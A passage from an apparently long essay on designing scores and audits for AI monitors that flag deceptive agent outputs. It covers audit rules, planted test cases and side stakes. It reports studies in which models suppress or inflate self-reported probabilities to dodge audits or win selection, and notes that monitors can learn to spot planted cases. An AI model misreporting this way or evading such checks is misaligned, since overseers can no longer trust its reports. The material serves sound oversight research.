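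A larger bonus strengthens the judge's incentive to read, since multiplying the bonus by 100 also multiplies the expected gain from reading by 100. Planting deceptive cases also helps, because it makes deception less rare in what the judge sees. If half the outputs were deceptive, perfect reading would be worth 0.25 per output under the Brier score and 0.5 under the best rule. Li and colleagues note that the incentive falls in proportion to the chance of a check, so a judge whose reports are checked one time in ten has a tenth of the incentive to read.

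They also found that a developer can get much more effort for the same maximum bonus by scoring several items together. Their rule scores the judge only on the item where the judge expects to earn most, which is usually its most surprising finding. Suppose a bonus that can vary by $100 covers a batch of 100 independent outputs, each with a 1% chance of being deceptive. If the bonus depends on the average of the 100 Brier scores, a judge who reads perfectly expects to earn about $1 more than one who doesn't read. Suppose instead that the judge can name one output or none, gaining $99 if the named output is deceptive and losing $1 if it is honest. A judge who names an output at random expects to earn nothing. A perfect reader finds at least one deceptive output in 63% of batches, so reading is worth about $63.

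This works in theory because Li and colleagues treat effort as all or nothing. A real overseer could stop reading a batch at the first lie. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) lets the judge choose which items to work on. It proves that one of two simple designs always achieves at least a fixed fraction of the best possible result. One design adds up separate scores and cuts off the total at the permitted limits. The other gives the full score if the reports meet a set standard and nothing otherwise.

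### Paying for precision

Many judges choose both whether to investigate and how much. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) models this with a biased coin. An expert must state the probability that the coin will land heads tomorrow. The expert starts out considering every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, and can flip the coin today as often as it likes at a fixed cost k per flip. *Will it Rain Tomorrow?* (Noarov, 2020) gives the example of a weather forecaster who pays for each computer simulation of the next day.

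Each flip raises the expected reward by less than the one before. If the coin's true probability of heads is x, the next flip after n flips raises it by about x(1 − x)G″(x)/(2n²), where G″(x) is the rule's weight at x. The expert stops when this gain falls to k, after about √(x(1 − x)G″(x)/(2k)) flips. A rule with more weight near x therefore leads the expert to flip such coins more times, but four times the weight only doubles the number of flips. Since the error shrinks with the square root of that number, halving the error takes sixteen times the weight.

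Neyman and colleagues put all rules on one scale, where an expert who never flips gets 0 and one who knows every coin's bias averages 1, and found the rule with the smallest average error. As k approaches 0, the average error exceeds that minimum by about 3% under the log score, 10% under the Brier score and 17% under the spherical score. If a flip costs one ten-thousandth of the perfect expert's average pay, the formula gives an error of about 2.5 percentage points under the log score and 2.6 under the Brier score.

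So an overseer's employer has little to gain from an unusual scoring rule if it cares equally about errors at every probability. The model fits rare deception less well, because it assumes that all coin biases are equally likely and that heads and tails matter equally, whereas most outputs have a very low probability of deception and misses matter more than false alarms. The mathematical result also holds only when flips cost very little, although simulations showed a similar pattern at higher costs. The link between weight and evidence still applies, so a developer who wants judges to investigate outputs with about a 5% probability of deception most thoroughly should put extra weight there.

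### What a single threshold leaves out

A judge on the yes-or-no contract reports only whether it thinks the probability of deception is above or below 5%. Reviewers can't tell a 6% case from a 60% case, so they don't know which to read first. They also lose evidence that only matters in combination. Suppose two monitors with independent evidence each raise the probability of deception for an output from 1% to 3%. Neither would flag the output or earn anything for reading it, but their combined evidence implies a probability of about 8.7%, which is enough to justify a check.

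Revising the costs is also harder without probabilities. If the developer later decides that a miss is only four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold rises to 20%, and somebody must judge the flagged outputs again to find the ones above it. Such revisions are likely. Even for a disease with decades of data, the tamoxifen thresholds of 1.66% and 3% imply that a missed case is either 59 or 32 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Costs also differ from case to case. Flores and colleagues point out that prostate cancer patients may all value survival but disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are. The costs of missing deceptive outputs vary at least as much, since a false report about old emails rarely does as much damage as one about a payment.

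A dispute about costs doesn't always affect the decision. Of the diligent judge's flags, 90 are right and 495 are wrong, so acting on them is worthwhile if a miss is more than 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Checking the unflagged outputs as well would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than 940 times as bad. People who disagree about whether a miss is 10 or 100 times as bad can therefore use the same flags. The dispute matters more when a judge reports finer gradations of probability, because many of its reports may fall between the thresholds that the two sides would set.

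A developer can keep most of the weight near the decision threshold and still reward honest probabilities across the whole range. Li and colleagues note that a slight change to their one-threshold rule makes it strictly proper while barely weakening the incentive. In the running example, the developer could give 90% of the score to thresholds between 2% and 10% and the other 10% to the ordinary Brier score. The diligent judge would then earn 50.7 points more than a judge who always says 1%, but only 8.8 points more if it reported its flags as certain. An overseer who believed an output was 30% likely to be deceptive but reported 4% would score 0.16 lower on average than by reporting 30%, more than twice the loss under the Brier score alone. Reporting 95% would lose only 0.04, a tenth of the Brier penalty, because the output would still be checked at every threshold from 2% to 10%.

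## When the flag decides which outputs are checked

All the scores described so far depend on y, which somebody has to establish. An audit does this through a labor-intensive check, such as reading an agent's whole record and comparing each claim with what the tools returned. A team that can't carry out 10,000 audits will naturally audit the outputs that the judge flagged. This is a good way to find deception, since 15% of the diligent judge's flags are right, while only about one in 940 of its unflagged outputs is deceptive. But the judge's flags then determine which of its own reports get a score.

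### Safe silence and free flags

Suppose the team audits every output that the judge rates above the 5% decision threshold, and penalizes the judge by the squared error (y − p)² on those outputs alone. A judge who believes an output has a probability q = 0.3 of being deceptive, and reports 30%, expects a penalty of q(1 − q) = 0.21. If the judge reports 4% instead, the team doesn't audit the output and the judge loses nothing. A judge can therefore avoid every penalty by never reporting more than 5%.

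Suppose the team instead rewards the judge with the Brier score 1 − (y − p)², again only on audited outputs. A judge who believes 30% expects 0.79 for reporting 30% and nothing for reporting 4%. But a judge who is sure that an output is honest gets 0.996 for reporting 6% and nothing for reporting 0%, so the judge scores best by flagging every output. The two schemes differ only by one point per audited output, which wouldn't change the best report if the team scored every output. A bug bounty also encourages judges to flag everything, in a cruder way.

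The yes-or-no contract from the previous section avoids both problems. The judge earns 0 for not flagging an output, whether or not it is deceptive, so the team can pay the judge without auditing any unflagged output. A probability score can work the same way if it gives 0 for every report up to 5% and puts weight only on higher thresholds. With the Brier score's weights above 5%, a judge who believes 30% expects (0.30 − 0.05)², or 0.0625, for reporting 30%, and 0 for reporting 4%. But this score gives the judge no reason to distinguish a 4% case from a 0.1% case, and the team doesn't learn how much deception the judge misses.

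### Misses that never come to light

If the team audits only the diligent judge's flags, it finds 90 deceptive outputs and no misses. Under this kind of audit, any judge who catches at least one deceptive output appears to have 100% recall, no matter how many they missed.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example with 500 patients. Doctors take biopsies from 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and find disease in 50. They also take biopsies from 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find disease in 5. Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, a recall of 91%. But doctors tested only a tenth of the patients with normal scans, so that group probably has about 50 cases in total. They tested three quarters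 of the patients with abnormal scans, so that group has about 67. The scan's real recall is about 67 out of 117, or 57%.

This correction depends heavily on a few patients. If the 40 biopsies had found two cases instead of five, the estimate would be 77%. With one case it would be 87%, and with none 100%. The bias itself is common. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a review of thyroid diagnosis, found that it was the most frequent bias in the studies reviewed, because laboratories usually examined only the nodules that surgeons had removed.

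### Audits in proportion to the report

A compromise between auditing everything and auditing only flagged items is to audit an item more often the higher the judge rates it. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed how this can go wrong. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who built AgentDecept.) It studies how models report their own reasons, not how judges flag deception. A model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the question influenced its answer.

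In one example, a manager must choose between a 28-year-old White man who arrives on time and a more experienced 35-year-old Black woman who arrives five minutes late. The model picks the man. A verifier then changes one factor at a time. If replacing "White man" with "Asian woman" leaves the answer unchanged, identity had no influence. If the answer changes when the verifier removes the job's punctuality requirement, that requirement had a large influence.

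Let d be a factor's true influence, the share of possible replacements that would change the answer. The verifier estimates d by trying n replacements, usually three, and deducts the squared difference between this estimate and the model's report p. The expected deduction is (p − d)² + d(1 − d)/n. The last term is noise from the small number of trials, and it adds to the expected deduction even for an honest model.

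Each trial costs money, so the verifier can audit only k of the m factors. Under the proportional rule, it audits factor j with probability kp_j / Σp, where Σp is the sum of all the reports. The model's expected score is then

−Σ (kp_j / Σp) × [(p_j − d_j)² + d_j(1 − d_j)/n].

Suppose two factors each have an influence of 0.5, and the verifier audits one of them with three trials. An honest model expects to lose 0.083 from noise. A model that reports 0 for both avoids the audit and loses nothing. The scoring rule is strictly proper if every factor has a fixed chance of an audit, but here the model can lower that chance by lying. The model gains nothing by lying if each factor's influence is exactly 0 or 1, as in the hiring example, because there is no noise and an honest report does equally well.

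A bonus B for each reported factor that the verifier audits creates the opposite problem, because the model gains by claiming that irrelevant factors mattered. Reporting p_j for a factor with no influence has an expected payoff of (kp_j / Σp) × (B − p_j²), which is positive for any p_j between 0 and √B.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues proved that a fixed chance of an audit removes both incentives. If the verifier audits factor j with probability s_j whatever the model reports, a false report lowers the expected score by s_j(p_j − d_j)², and the noise costs the same either way. The verifier can also mix the two methods by spending a share α of its budget evenly on all factors and the rest in proportion to the reports. This audit floor gives every factor a minimum chance of an audit that doesn't depend on the report. Honesty then beats reporting all zeros if

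α > 1/(1 + A), where A = Σd × Σd² / (m × Σ[d × d(1 − d)/n]).

In the two-factor example, A is 3, so more than 25% of the budget must go to the floor. With ten trials per audit instead of three, 9% is enough.

The proof compares honesty only with complete suppression. Under a mixed rule, the model can still gain from some small distortions if some factors are noisier than others. It can move audits elsewhere by slightly under-reporting the noisiest factor. The gain is proportional to the size of the distortion, but the penalty is proportional to its square, so the gain exceeds the penalty when the distortion is small enough.

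The team tested the theory on three Qwen and two DeepSeek models, with 200 problems from each of four benchmarks: BBQ (social bias), GSM8K (school mathematics), HotpotQA (questions about several paragraphs) and StrategyQA (common-sense yes-or-no questions). The team then used the influences measured in these 4,000 cases to compute the highest-scoring reports under each rule.

| Audit rule | Honest | Suppressed | Inflated |
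|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 63.1% | 36.9% | 0% |
| Proportional with bonus | 36.5% | 0.4% | 63.1% |
| Independent of the report | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With a 10% floor, about 98% of the reports were honest. The 63.1% in the first row probably overstates how well the proportional rule worked. The bonus led the program to inflate exactly the same share, which suggests that these were the factors with no influence, where zero is the honest report. If so, the proportional rule suppressed every factor that had any influence. Results were similar for other proper rules. On a subsample of 600 cases with proportional audits, the program suppressed 39.7% of factors under both the Brier and log scores and 26.1% under the spherical score. A 10% floor made 98.4% of reports honest under all three. The program searched a grid of only 50 values, so it would miss very small lies.

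The evidence from real models is weaker. When the researchers listed the possible reports with their expected rewards, the models almost always chose suppression under proportional audits and honesty under fixed ones. But the prompt told them to pick the highest number, so this mainly shows that they can follow that instruction. When they had to work out the rewards from a description of the rule, they chose the honest report much less often. Over repeated rounds with feedback, proportional audits led to more suppression, which the paper treats as evidence of a shift toward suppression rather than a settled strategy.

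A model can also under-report without any strategy. One question described a job interview in which Helen failed the mathematics questions and John did well, and asked who was good at mathematics. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly answered John, but its answer changed when the verifier altered the candidates' identities. It had rated identity as having zero influence, so proportional audits would never have checked that factor.

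The same argument applies to flags, with the probability that an output is deceptive in place of a factor's influence. The 10% figure does not apply, however, because an output is either deceptive or honest. A judge who honestly reports 30% is always off by 0.3 or 0.7, and more trials cannot reduce that noise. If a team audits every flagged output and 5% of the rest, a judge who believes 30% expects to lose 0.21 by reporting it but only 0.014 by reporting 4% to avoid a flag. Honest reporting would have the lower expected loss only if the team audited more than about 76% of unflagged outputs.

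### Dividing by the chance of an audit

The standard solution is to make each rare audit count for more. The team audits each output with a known chance ε, fixed before the judge reports, and divides the resulting score S by ε. Outputs that escape an audit score 0. The judge's expected score is

ε × S/ε + (1 − ε) × 0 = S,

which is what it would get if the team audited everything. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. The chance can also differ between flagged and unflagged outputs, as long as the team sets the rule in advance and divides by the chance that applied. The table shows the effect on a judge who believes 30%, when the team audits all flagged outputs and deducts squared errors.

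| Treatment of unflagged outputs | Reports 30% | Reports 4% |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | −0.21 | 0 |
| 5% audited, ordinary deductions | −0.21 | −0.014 |
| 5% audited, deductions multiplied by 20 | −0.21 | −0.278 |

In the last row, hedging costs the judge 0.0676, exactly as it does when the team audits everything.

Economists and computer scientists worked out this correction for decision markets, where experts forecast how several options would turn out and the decision maker tries only one. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) describe a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to be profitable. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind 2/5. An expert who knows that solar's real chance is only 1/3 earns nothing by saying so, because the company then chooses wind and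 never tests the solar forecast. If the expert also falsely claims that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar and the expert expects to gain 2/9 of a point. The same researchers proved in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that dividing each score by the chance of trying that option makes honesty the best strategy, and that no scoring rule can be strictly proper in such a market if some option has no chance of being tried. A team that wants a judge of deception to give honest probabilities below the threshold too must therefore audit some unflagged outputs.

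The correction adds random variation to the score. For a given S, the variance of the weighted score is S²(1 − ε)/ε, which grows roughly as 1/ε. It is 19S² if the team audits 5% of outputs and 99S² if it audits 1%.

In the running example, the team audits all 585 outputs that the diligent judge flagged and about 471 of the 9,415 others (one in 20), for a total of 1,056. Ten of the unflagged outputs are deceptive, so the team finds an average of 0.5 misses. About 60% of the time it finds none, so the judge's estimated recall is 100%. If it finds one, that counts as 20 misses, and the estimate falls to 82%. The estimated number of misses is right on average, but its standard deviation is 14 when the true number is 10. Over a million outputs with the same rates, the true number would be 1,000 and the standard deviation 138, so the estimate would be precise enough for most purposes.

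A team can avoid some of this noise by counting losses instead of rewards. If it awards 20[1 − (y − p)²] points for each audited unflagged output, the judge gets about 20 points nearly every time, so the total depends mostly on how many audits the team happens to draw and has a standard deviation of about 420 points. If the team deducts 20(y − p)² instead, the standard deviation falls to about 14 points and the incentives stay the same.

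The weighting also requires large penalties. The penalty for a confident miss is almost 20 points, and capping the deduction at 1 point per output restores the incentive to stay silent. As Chen and colleagues point out, the largest possible loss grows without limit as the chance of observation approaches zero.

The audits must be random and the judge must not be able to predict them, or it could read carefully only when a check is coming. The team must also know the probability that each output is audited. If reviewers add outputs that users complained about, they should leave those out of the weighted score unless they can work out how likely each complaint was. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) states the general principle that a paid report may inform a decision but "must not write its own answer key". The auditor should therefore not see the judge's report, because an auditor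 who has just read a persuasive case for a flag may be too ready to confirm it.

### Spot checks in peer grading

Penalties of 20 points are awkward when the score sets someone's pay. An alternative from research on peer grading is to balance the incentives through the audit rates. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) considers students who grade each other's work as good or bad. Grading carefully takes effort. A teaching assistant checks some of the grades, and the student who gave a grade earns a reward only if the assistant checks it and agrees.

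If every grade has the same chance of a check, a lazy student can report whichever grade is more common. Zarkoob and colleagues proved that the scheme with the least work for the assistant checks the rarer grade more often. If students give three good grades for every bad one, the assistant is three times as likely to check a bad grade as a good one. A lazy student then expects the same reward from either grade, and only careful grading earns a higher reward. Honesty is each student's best strategy whatever the other students do.

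In the worked example, 80% of assignments are good, students and assistants are each right 90% of the time, and the reward is worth 25 times the effort. Three students grade each assignment. If every grade were checked at the same rate, the assistant would have to check half of the assignments. Checking students' good grades 10% of the time and bad grades 29% of the time lowers this to 18%. With ten students per assignment, the assistant checks 23%. When a check on one student has already produced the assistant's grade, the scheme sometimes ignores that grade for another student. Using it for everyone would remove the difference between the two rates and require more checks overall.

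Here the checks depend on the reports without encouraging lies, because a check can only earn the student a reward and the designers chose rates that balance. In the game of Zhang, Wang and colleagues, by contrast, a check could only lower the model's score. Practice is often less exact. For example, the grading software described in *Mechanical TA 2* (2021) picks assignments to check at random by default, but instructors can target high grades for checking, which could create new incentives to misreport if they don't adjust the rewards.

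The same approach works for yes-or-no flags. Suppose a judge earns 1 point whenever an audit confirms its verdict and never loses points, and the team audits every flagged output and a share ε of the rest. If an output is deceptive with probability q, flagging it earns q points on average and not flagging it earns ε(1 − q), so flagging earns more when q is above ε/(1 + ε). This threshold is exactly 0.05 if the team audits one unflagged output in 19, or about 5.3%. The diligent judge then expects 585 points, compared with 521 for flagging nothing and 100 for flagging everything.

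### Planted cases

Random audits of unflagged outputs find few misses because deception is rare. A team can get many more labels from planted cases, which are outputs of known status mixed in with real ones. If it plants 1,000 deceptive outputs, it can estimate a recall of 90% with a standard error of about one percentage point without auditing any of them.

Airports have used this method for years in threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of real bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that it exposes screeners to threats more often and gives them regular feedback. European rules require screeners at many airports to retrain and pass a test before they resume work if their hit rate is too low.

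Planted cases also keep checking worthwhile when real errors are rare. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) model an AI auditor that is rewarded for catching bad answers and penalized for checks and false alarms. If it doesn't check, it gets neither reward nor penalty. As the AI it oversees becomes more reliable, the expected reward from checking falls, and eventually the auditor does better to stop.

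But planted cases change the base rate, so the team has to correct the judge's probabilities before using them. Adding 1,000 deceptive outputs to the running example gives 1,100 deceptive and 9,900 honest ones, which raises the deceptive share from 1% to 10%. The odds of deception rise from 1:99 to 1:9, so they multiply by 11. A judge who knows the new mix, and can't tell planted cases from real ones, will multiply its odds for every output by 11 too. To get the probability for a real output, the team divides the reported odds by 11:

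corrected probability = p / (p + 11(1 − p)).

The correction turns a report of 50% into 8.3% and one of 10% into 1%. The decision threshold of 5% corresponds to an uncorrected report of 36.7%. In the new mix, the diligent judge flags 990 deceptive outputs and 495 honest ones, so 66.7% of its flags are right. The correction turns this back into 15.4%, the precision on real outputs. A team that skipped the correction and checked every real output with a report above 5% would check some with only about a 0.5% chance of being deceptive.

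If only planted cases count towards the score, they must include honest outputs. Otherwise, the judge scores best by always reporting a deception probability of 1. The correction also assumes that planted lies are about as hard to spot as real ones.

That is difficult to arrange. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 projected images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible artifact, such as a gun that seemed to pass through a shoe, or an unrealistic scenario, such as a weapon lying where no attacker would hide it. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of images of bags. A screener who learns to look for such signs can get a high hit rate without getting better at finding real weapons.

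Judges can also recognise planted cases by comparing the cases they receive. Companies that pay people online for small tasks often include "gold questions" with known answers. *Quality Control Attack Schemes in Crowdsourcing* notes that these should be indistinguishable from the other tasks and not repeat, which makes them expensive to write. Checco, Bates and Demartini showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that colluding workers can identify gold questions because their number is limited. A monitor trained repeatedly on the same planted cases could learn to recognise them on its own.

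AI judges don't always notice artificial material. In *OSynth* (2026), GPT-5.4 read 50 real and 50 synthetic meeting transcripts and recognised only 18% of the synthetic ones. It called 91 of the 100 real, so it may have labelled transcripts real by default unless something stood out. People who correctly spotted synthetic excerpts mentioned overly explicit agendas, very little overlapping speech and unusually clean changes of topic, and a monitor could learn to use the same clues if its score depended on them. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures a related ability, how well models can tell tests from real use, with 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use.

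Random audits can reveal whether a judge has learned to recognise planted cases. A judge that flags all 1,000 planted cases and no real outputs has 100% recall on the planted cases but misses all 100 real deceptions. Randomly auditing 5% of the unflagged outputs would find about five of these. The same audits would find five or more misses by the diligent judge only about once in 16,000 tries.

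## When the flag decides what is done about the output

Judges may have a stake in what happens after they report. A flag may stop a release, draw reviewers' attention to a monitor, or annoy an overseer's manager. Audits don't remove this stake, because the judge gains or loses from the decision whether or not the report was right.

Suppose people act on every output that the judge rates above the 5% decision threshold, and the judge values that action, or its absence, at b. The judge gets all of b as soon as its report crosses the threshold, but the cost of misreporting builds up slowly. If the developer multiplies the Brier score by a weight η, a report that is d away from the judge's belief lowers the expected reward by ηd². If the judge has to move its report by d to cross the threshold, misreporting pays whenever

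b > ηd².

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for AI agents that compete to be selected. Some beliefs lie close enough to the threshold that misreporting them benefits the reporter, however large η is.

In the running example, even a tiny stake in whether outputs are flagged can undo the diligent judge's work. Suppose the judge is an overseer whose Brier bonus can vary by $1 per output, and who believes that each of the 585 suspicious outputs has a 15.4% chance of being deceptive. Reporting 5% instead, which avoids a flag, costs the overseer (0.154 − 0.05)² dollars per output, or about one cent. If flags annoy the manager, and the overseer would give up two cents to avoid each annoyance, the overseer does best to report 5% for all 585. Nobody then checks any output, and the total loss rises from 685 to 1,900. An overseer who wants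 people to act can report just over 5% for an output that is certainly honest, which costs only a quarter of a cent.

Raising η helps slowly. Misreporting pays for beliefs within √(b/η) of the threshold, so the developer must quadruple the bonus to halve that distance.

Changing the shape of the score helps more. Under the yes-or-no contract, flagging an output earns η(q − t) on average. A stake of two cents per flag moves the judge's threshold from 5% to 7%, and the overseer still flags all 585 outputs. This contract resists side stakes better because the amount a judge loses by a wrong decision grows in proportion to the distance from the threshold, not with its square. It doesn't reward exact probabilities, but a developer who expects side stakes has a good reason to put much of the score's weight at the threshold.

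### An approval rule that sorts well makes reports dishonest

In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) studied a developer who can choose how to respond to reports but can't change how they are scored. An AI agent wants permission to act without human review. It privately believes its action will succeed with probability q, and it reports a probability p. It earns a proper score for the report and also values approval. The developer announces in advance how the chance of approval will depend on p.

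Agents report honestly only if approval doesn't depend on their reports, but then the developer can't tell good requests from bad ones. Trying to make good decisions therefore leads the developer to create the dishonesty. If the chance of approval rises linearly with the report, then under the Brier score, agents away from the ends of the scale all inflate their reports by the same amount, and anyone who knows that amount can subtract it. But a linear rule sorts agents badly if the developer wants to approve only those with more than a 40% chance of success, because an agent at 39% gets approval almost as often as one at 41%. Lovén and Tarkoma proved that when perfect sorting is possible, the developer's best rule is never linear.

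The developer can still sort the agents perfectly by moving the announced cutoff. In Lovén and Tarkoma's example, the true cutoff is 0.4 and approval is worth 0.09 times the weight on the Brier score. An agent at exactly 0.4 who reports 0.7 loses 0.3², or 0.09, times the same weight, which equals the value of approval. If the developer announces a cutoff of 0.7, agents below 0.4 would lose more by exaggerating to reach it than they would gain from approval, while those above 0.4 would lose less.

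| Agent's belief | Announced cutoff 0.4 | Announced cutoff 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Reports 0.05, rejected | Reports 0.05, rejected |
| 0.20 | Reports 0.40, approved | Reports 0.20, rejected |
| 0.39 | Reports 0.40, approved | Reports 0.39, rejected |
| 0.41 | Reports 0.41, approved | Reports 0.70, approved |
| 0.55 | Reports 0.55, approved | Reports 0.70, approved |
| 0.80 | Reports 0.80, approved | Reports 0.80, approved |

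With the obvious cutoff of 0.4, every agent whose belief is above 0.1 gets approval. With a cutoff of 0.7, the developer makes the same decisions it would make if it could read the agents' beliefs. This holds for any mix of good and bad requests, so the developer doesn't need to know the base rate.

The rule can raise the chance of approval gradually instead of switching at a single threshold. In the example, the chance could rise in a straight line from 0 at a report of 0.55 to 1 at 0.70, and the rule would still sort every agent correctly. This is the gentlest slope that does so, but a slightly gentler one does little harm because the loss grows only with the cube of the shortfall.

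The right cutoff to announce depends on the scoring rule. If the true cutoff is 0.6 and approval is worth 0.04 times the weight on the score, the announced cutoff should be 0.80 under the Brier score but about 0.73 under the log score. Sometimes no cutoff works. In the first example, an agent at 0.4 loses only 0.36 in expected score by reporting certainty, so if approval is worth more than that, some agents who should be rejected will gain by exaggerating, whatever the cutoff. The developer can then approve reports of 100% some of the time and reject all other reports. If approval is worth 0.72, approving half of the 100% reports deters every agent below 0.4, but also rejects half of the good requests.

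This limit is severe when deception is rare. Suppose a judge dislikes flags, and people should act on any output the judge thinks is more than 5% likely to be deceptive. The developer would have to lower the announced cutoff until the expected penalty for hiding a 5% belief equals the judge's stake in avoiding a flag. But under the Brier score, even a report of 0 adds an expected penalty of only 0.05², or 0.0025, so no announced cutoff can correct for a larger stake. The overseer with the annoyed manager has a stake eight times that limit. Under the log score, some cutoff always works, because the penalty for a report of 0 can be unlimited. For a stake of 0.01 on the log score's scale, the right announced cutoff is about 2.5%.

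The developer must also know how much the judge cares about the decision. Suppose the developer announces a cutoff of 0.7, as in the original example, but approval is worth 0.16 rather than 0.09. Every agent above 0.3 then gets approval. If approval is worth only 0.04, agents between 0.4 and 0.5 don't get approval even though they deserve it. For the same reason, one cutoff can't suit judges with different stakes. Lovén and Tarkoma note that inflated reports are hard to detect from outcomes, because the number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of the inflation. Their model covers only a single encounter.

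Even when the reports lead to perfect decisions, they are wrong for any other use. Agents with beliefs from just above 0.4 to 0.7 all report 0.7, so nobody can recover their beliefs from that. If their beliefs are evenly spread, their actual chance of success averages 0.55. Lovén and Tarkoma warn against such reports when someone else acts on the number, averages it with other forecasts or uses it to set a price. A team that ranks outputs by a monitor's reported probability, or combines the reports of several monitors, has the same problem.

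A related experiment found this bunching at the cutoff without a scheming agent. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 32 answers to each of 100 questions from Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. They calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities of the words it produced. A program then picked the answer with the best total of a Brier score and a bonus for confidence above a cutoff. On questions where the model's accuracy was below a cutoff of 0.7, 65.8% of the selected answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 18.6% without selection. With 32 answers to choose from, the largest bonus raised the average squared error by 41% compared with no bonus. The program knew the right answers, so the experiment measured which answers earn the highest reward, not how a model itself reports confidence. Training that reinforces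 high-reward answers applies a similar pressure.

### Compensating the judge for its stake

A developer who can also change the payment can get both honest reports and good decisions. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in a park unless the chance of rain is too high, in which case it moves to a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and would prefer the ceremony there. The mayor can pay the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the chosen venue. The forecaster's total gain is then just the score, so the forecaster does best by reporting honestly. Boutilier proved that every payment that makes honesty optimal for such an expert has this form.

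If a judge dislikes flags, the developer adds a payment instead of subtracting one. Suppose an overseer loses goodwill worth $5 to them each time their flag holds up a release. The developer then pays them an extra $5 for each such flag, whether or not it was right. The overseer doesn't need to know the cutoff beforehand, as long as the developer promises to compensate for whichever decision it makes. Without compensation, keeping the cutoff secret would weaken the incentive to misreport, but an overseer with a rough idea of the cutoff could still gain by misreporting near it.

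Errors in the compensation bring back a smaller version of the problem. If the compensation is $5 but the overseer loses only $4 of goodwill, the extra dollar rewards flagging. With a Brier bonus that can vary by $100 per output, the overseer can then gain from misreporting a probability by up to √(1/100), or 10 percentage points. Boutilier derived general bounds on such misreporting and showed that a developer can tighten them by making the score penalize misreports more sharply near the points where the decision changes.

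Compensation can also be expensive, because an expert may prefer to stay silent and hope for a favourable decision unless the payment makes reporting at least as attractive. Boutilier therefore recommends choosing experts whose interests match the decision maker's or whose stakes are small, unless an employer can require a forecast. For overseers, it may be cheaper to keep the manager from learning who raised each flag, which removes part of the overseers' stake.

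### Audited Pivot Scoring

Compensation alone leaves little margin for error when judges compete for a limited number of reviews. Suppose several monitors each submit a suspicious output, and reviewers have time for only one. One monitor believes its output has a 45% chance of being deceptive, while a rival reports 50% for another. Even if compensation exactly offsets the benefit of being chosen, reporting slightly over 50% worsens the first monitor's expected score by only about 0.05², or 0.0025, under a Brier score with a weight of 1. A small miscalculation could make the exaggeration look worthwhile.

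Zhou and colleagues designed Audited Pivot Scoring to widen this margin. It adds up four terms:

- It subtracts the benefit the agent gets from being selected, as Boutilier proposed.
- It pays a selected agent for the value of its contribution if an audit confirms it.
- It charges the agent for what the others lose because it took a place.
- It adds a strictly proper score, such as the Brier score.

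The third term is the pivot charge, which economists also use in auctions. In the example, the monitor that exaggerates displaces a rival whose reported value is 0.50, so it pays 0.50. Its own output is worth only 0.45 on average, so it loses another 0.05. Its total loss from exaggerating is now 0.0525, which is 21 times as much as before. A monitor that really believes 60% pays the same 0.50 and gains 0.10, so it still has an incentive to be chosen.

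The mechanism audits each candidate with a probability that doesn't depend on the reports, and divides the audited terms by that probability. Each agent then does best by reporting honestly, provided that agents care only about their average reward in the current round and the developer knows the benefit of selection.

Zhou and colleagues ran experiments on 200 web-search queries, each with six AI agents competing for two places. The agents ran on two Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each agent first stated its confidence that its material was relevant, then gave a final report under different reward rules. When selection was the only reward, agents raised their stated confidence by 0.218 on average compared with being asked again, and 95.8% of those that had started below the cutoff reported enough confidence to cross it. Adding a Brier score to the reward reduced the average increase to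 0.070, but 51.6% of the agents that had started below the cutoff still crossed it.

In a separate test, the agents had a tool that listed the expected reward for each possible report. The tool didn't mark the best one, and the agents still chose their own reports.

| Test and payment | Agents crossing the cutoff | Average distance from initial belief |
|---|---|---|
| No tool, selection benefit only | 95.8% | 0.387 |
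| No tool, Brier score added | 51.6% | 0.225 |
| Tool, Brier score without compensation | 75.3% | 0.325 |
| Tool, compensation and Brier score | 2.1% | 0.007 |
| Tool, Audited Pivot Scoring | 0.8% | 0.014 |

The Brier score alone did worse with the tool than without it. The two tests differed in other ways too, but a likely explanation is that the tool helped agents find profitable exaggerations they had missed. If so, more capable judges may exploit the same payment more thoroughly.

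Most of the improvement came from compensation. The simpler compensated scheme selected exactly the right agents in the right order on 92.5% of queries, compared with 85.5% for Audited Pivot Scoring. The pivot charge helped more when the calculations were wrong. In a simulation where a program chose the best report for each agent and the assumed benefit of selection was off by 5%, Audited Pivot Scoring made the right selection 46.5% of the time, compared with about 15% for the simpler scheme.

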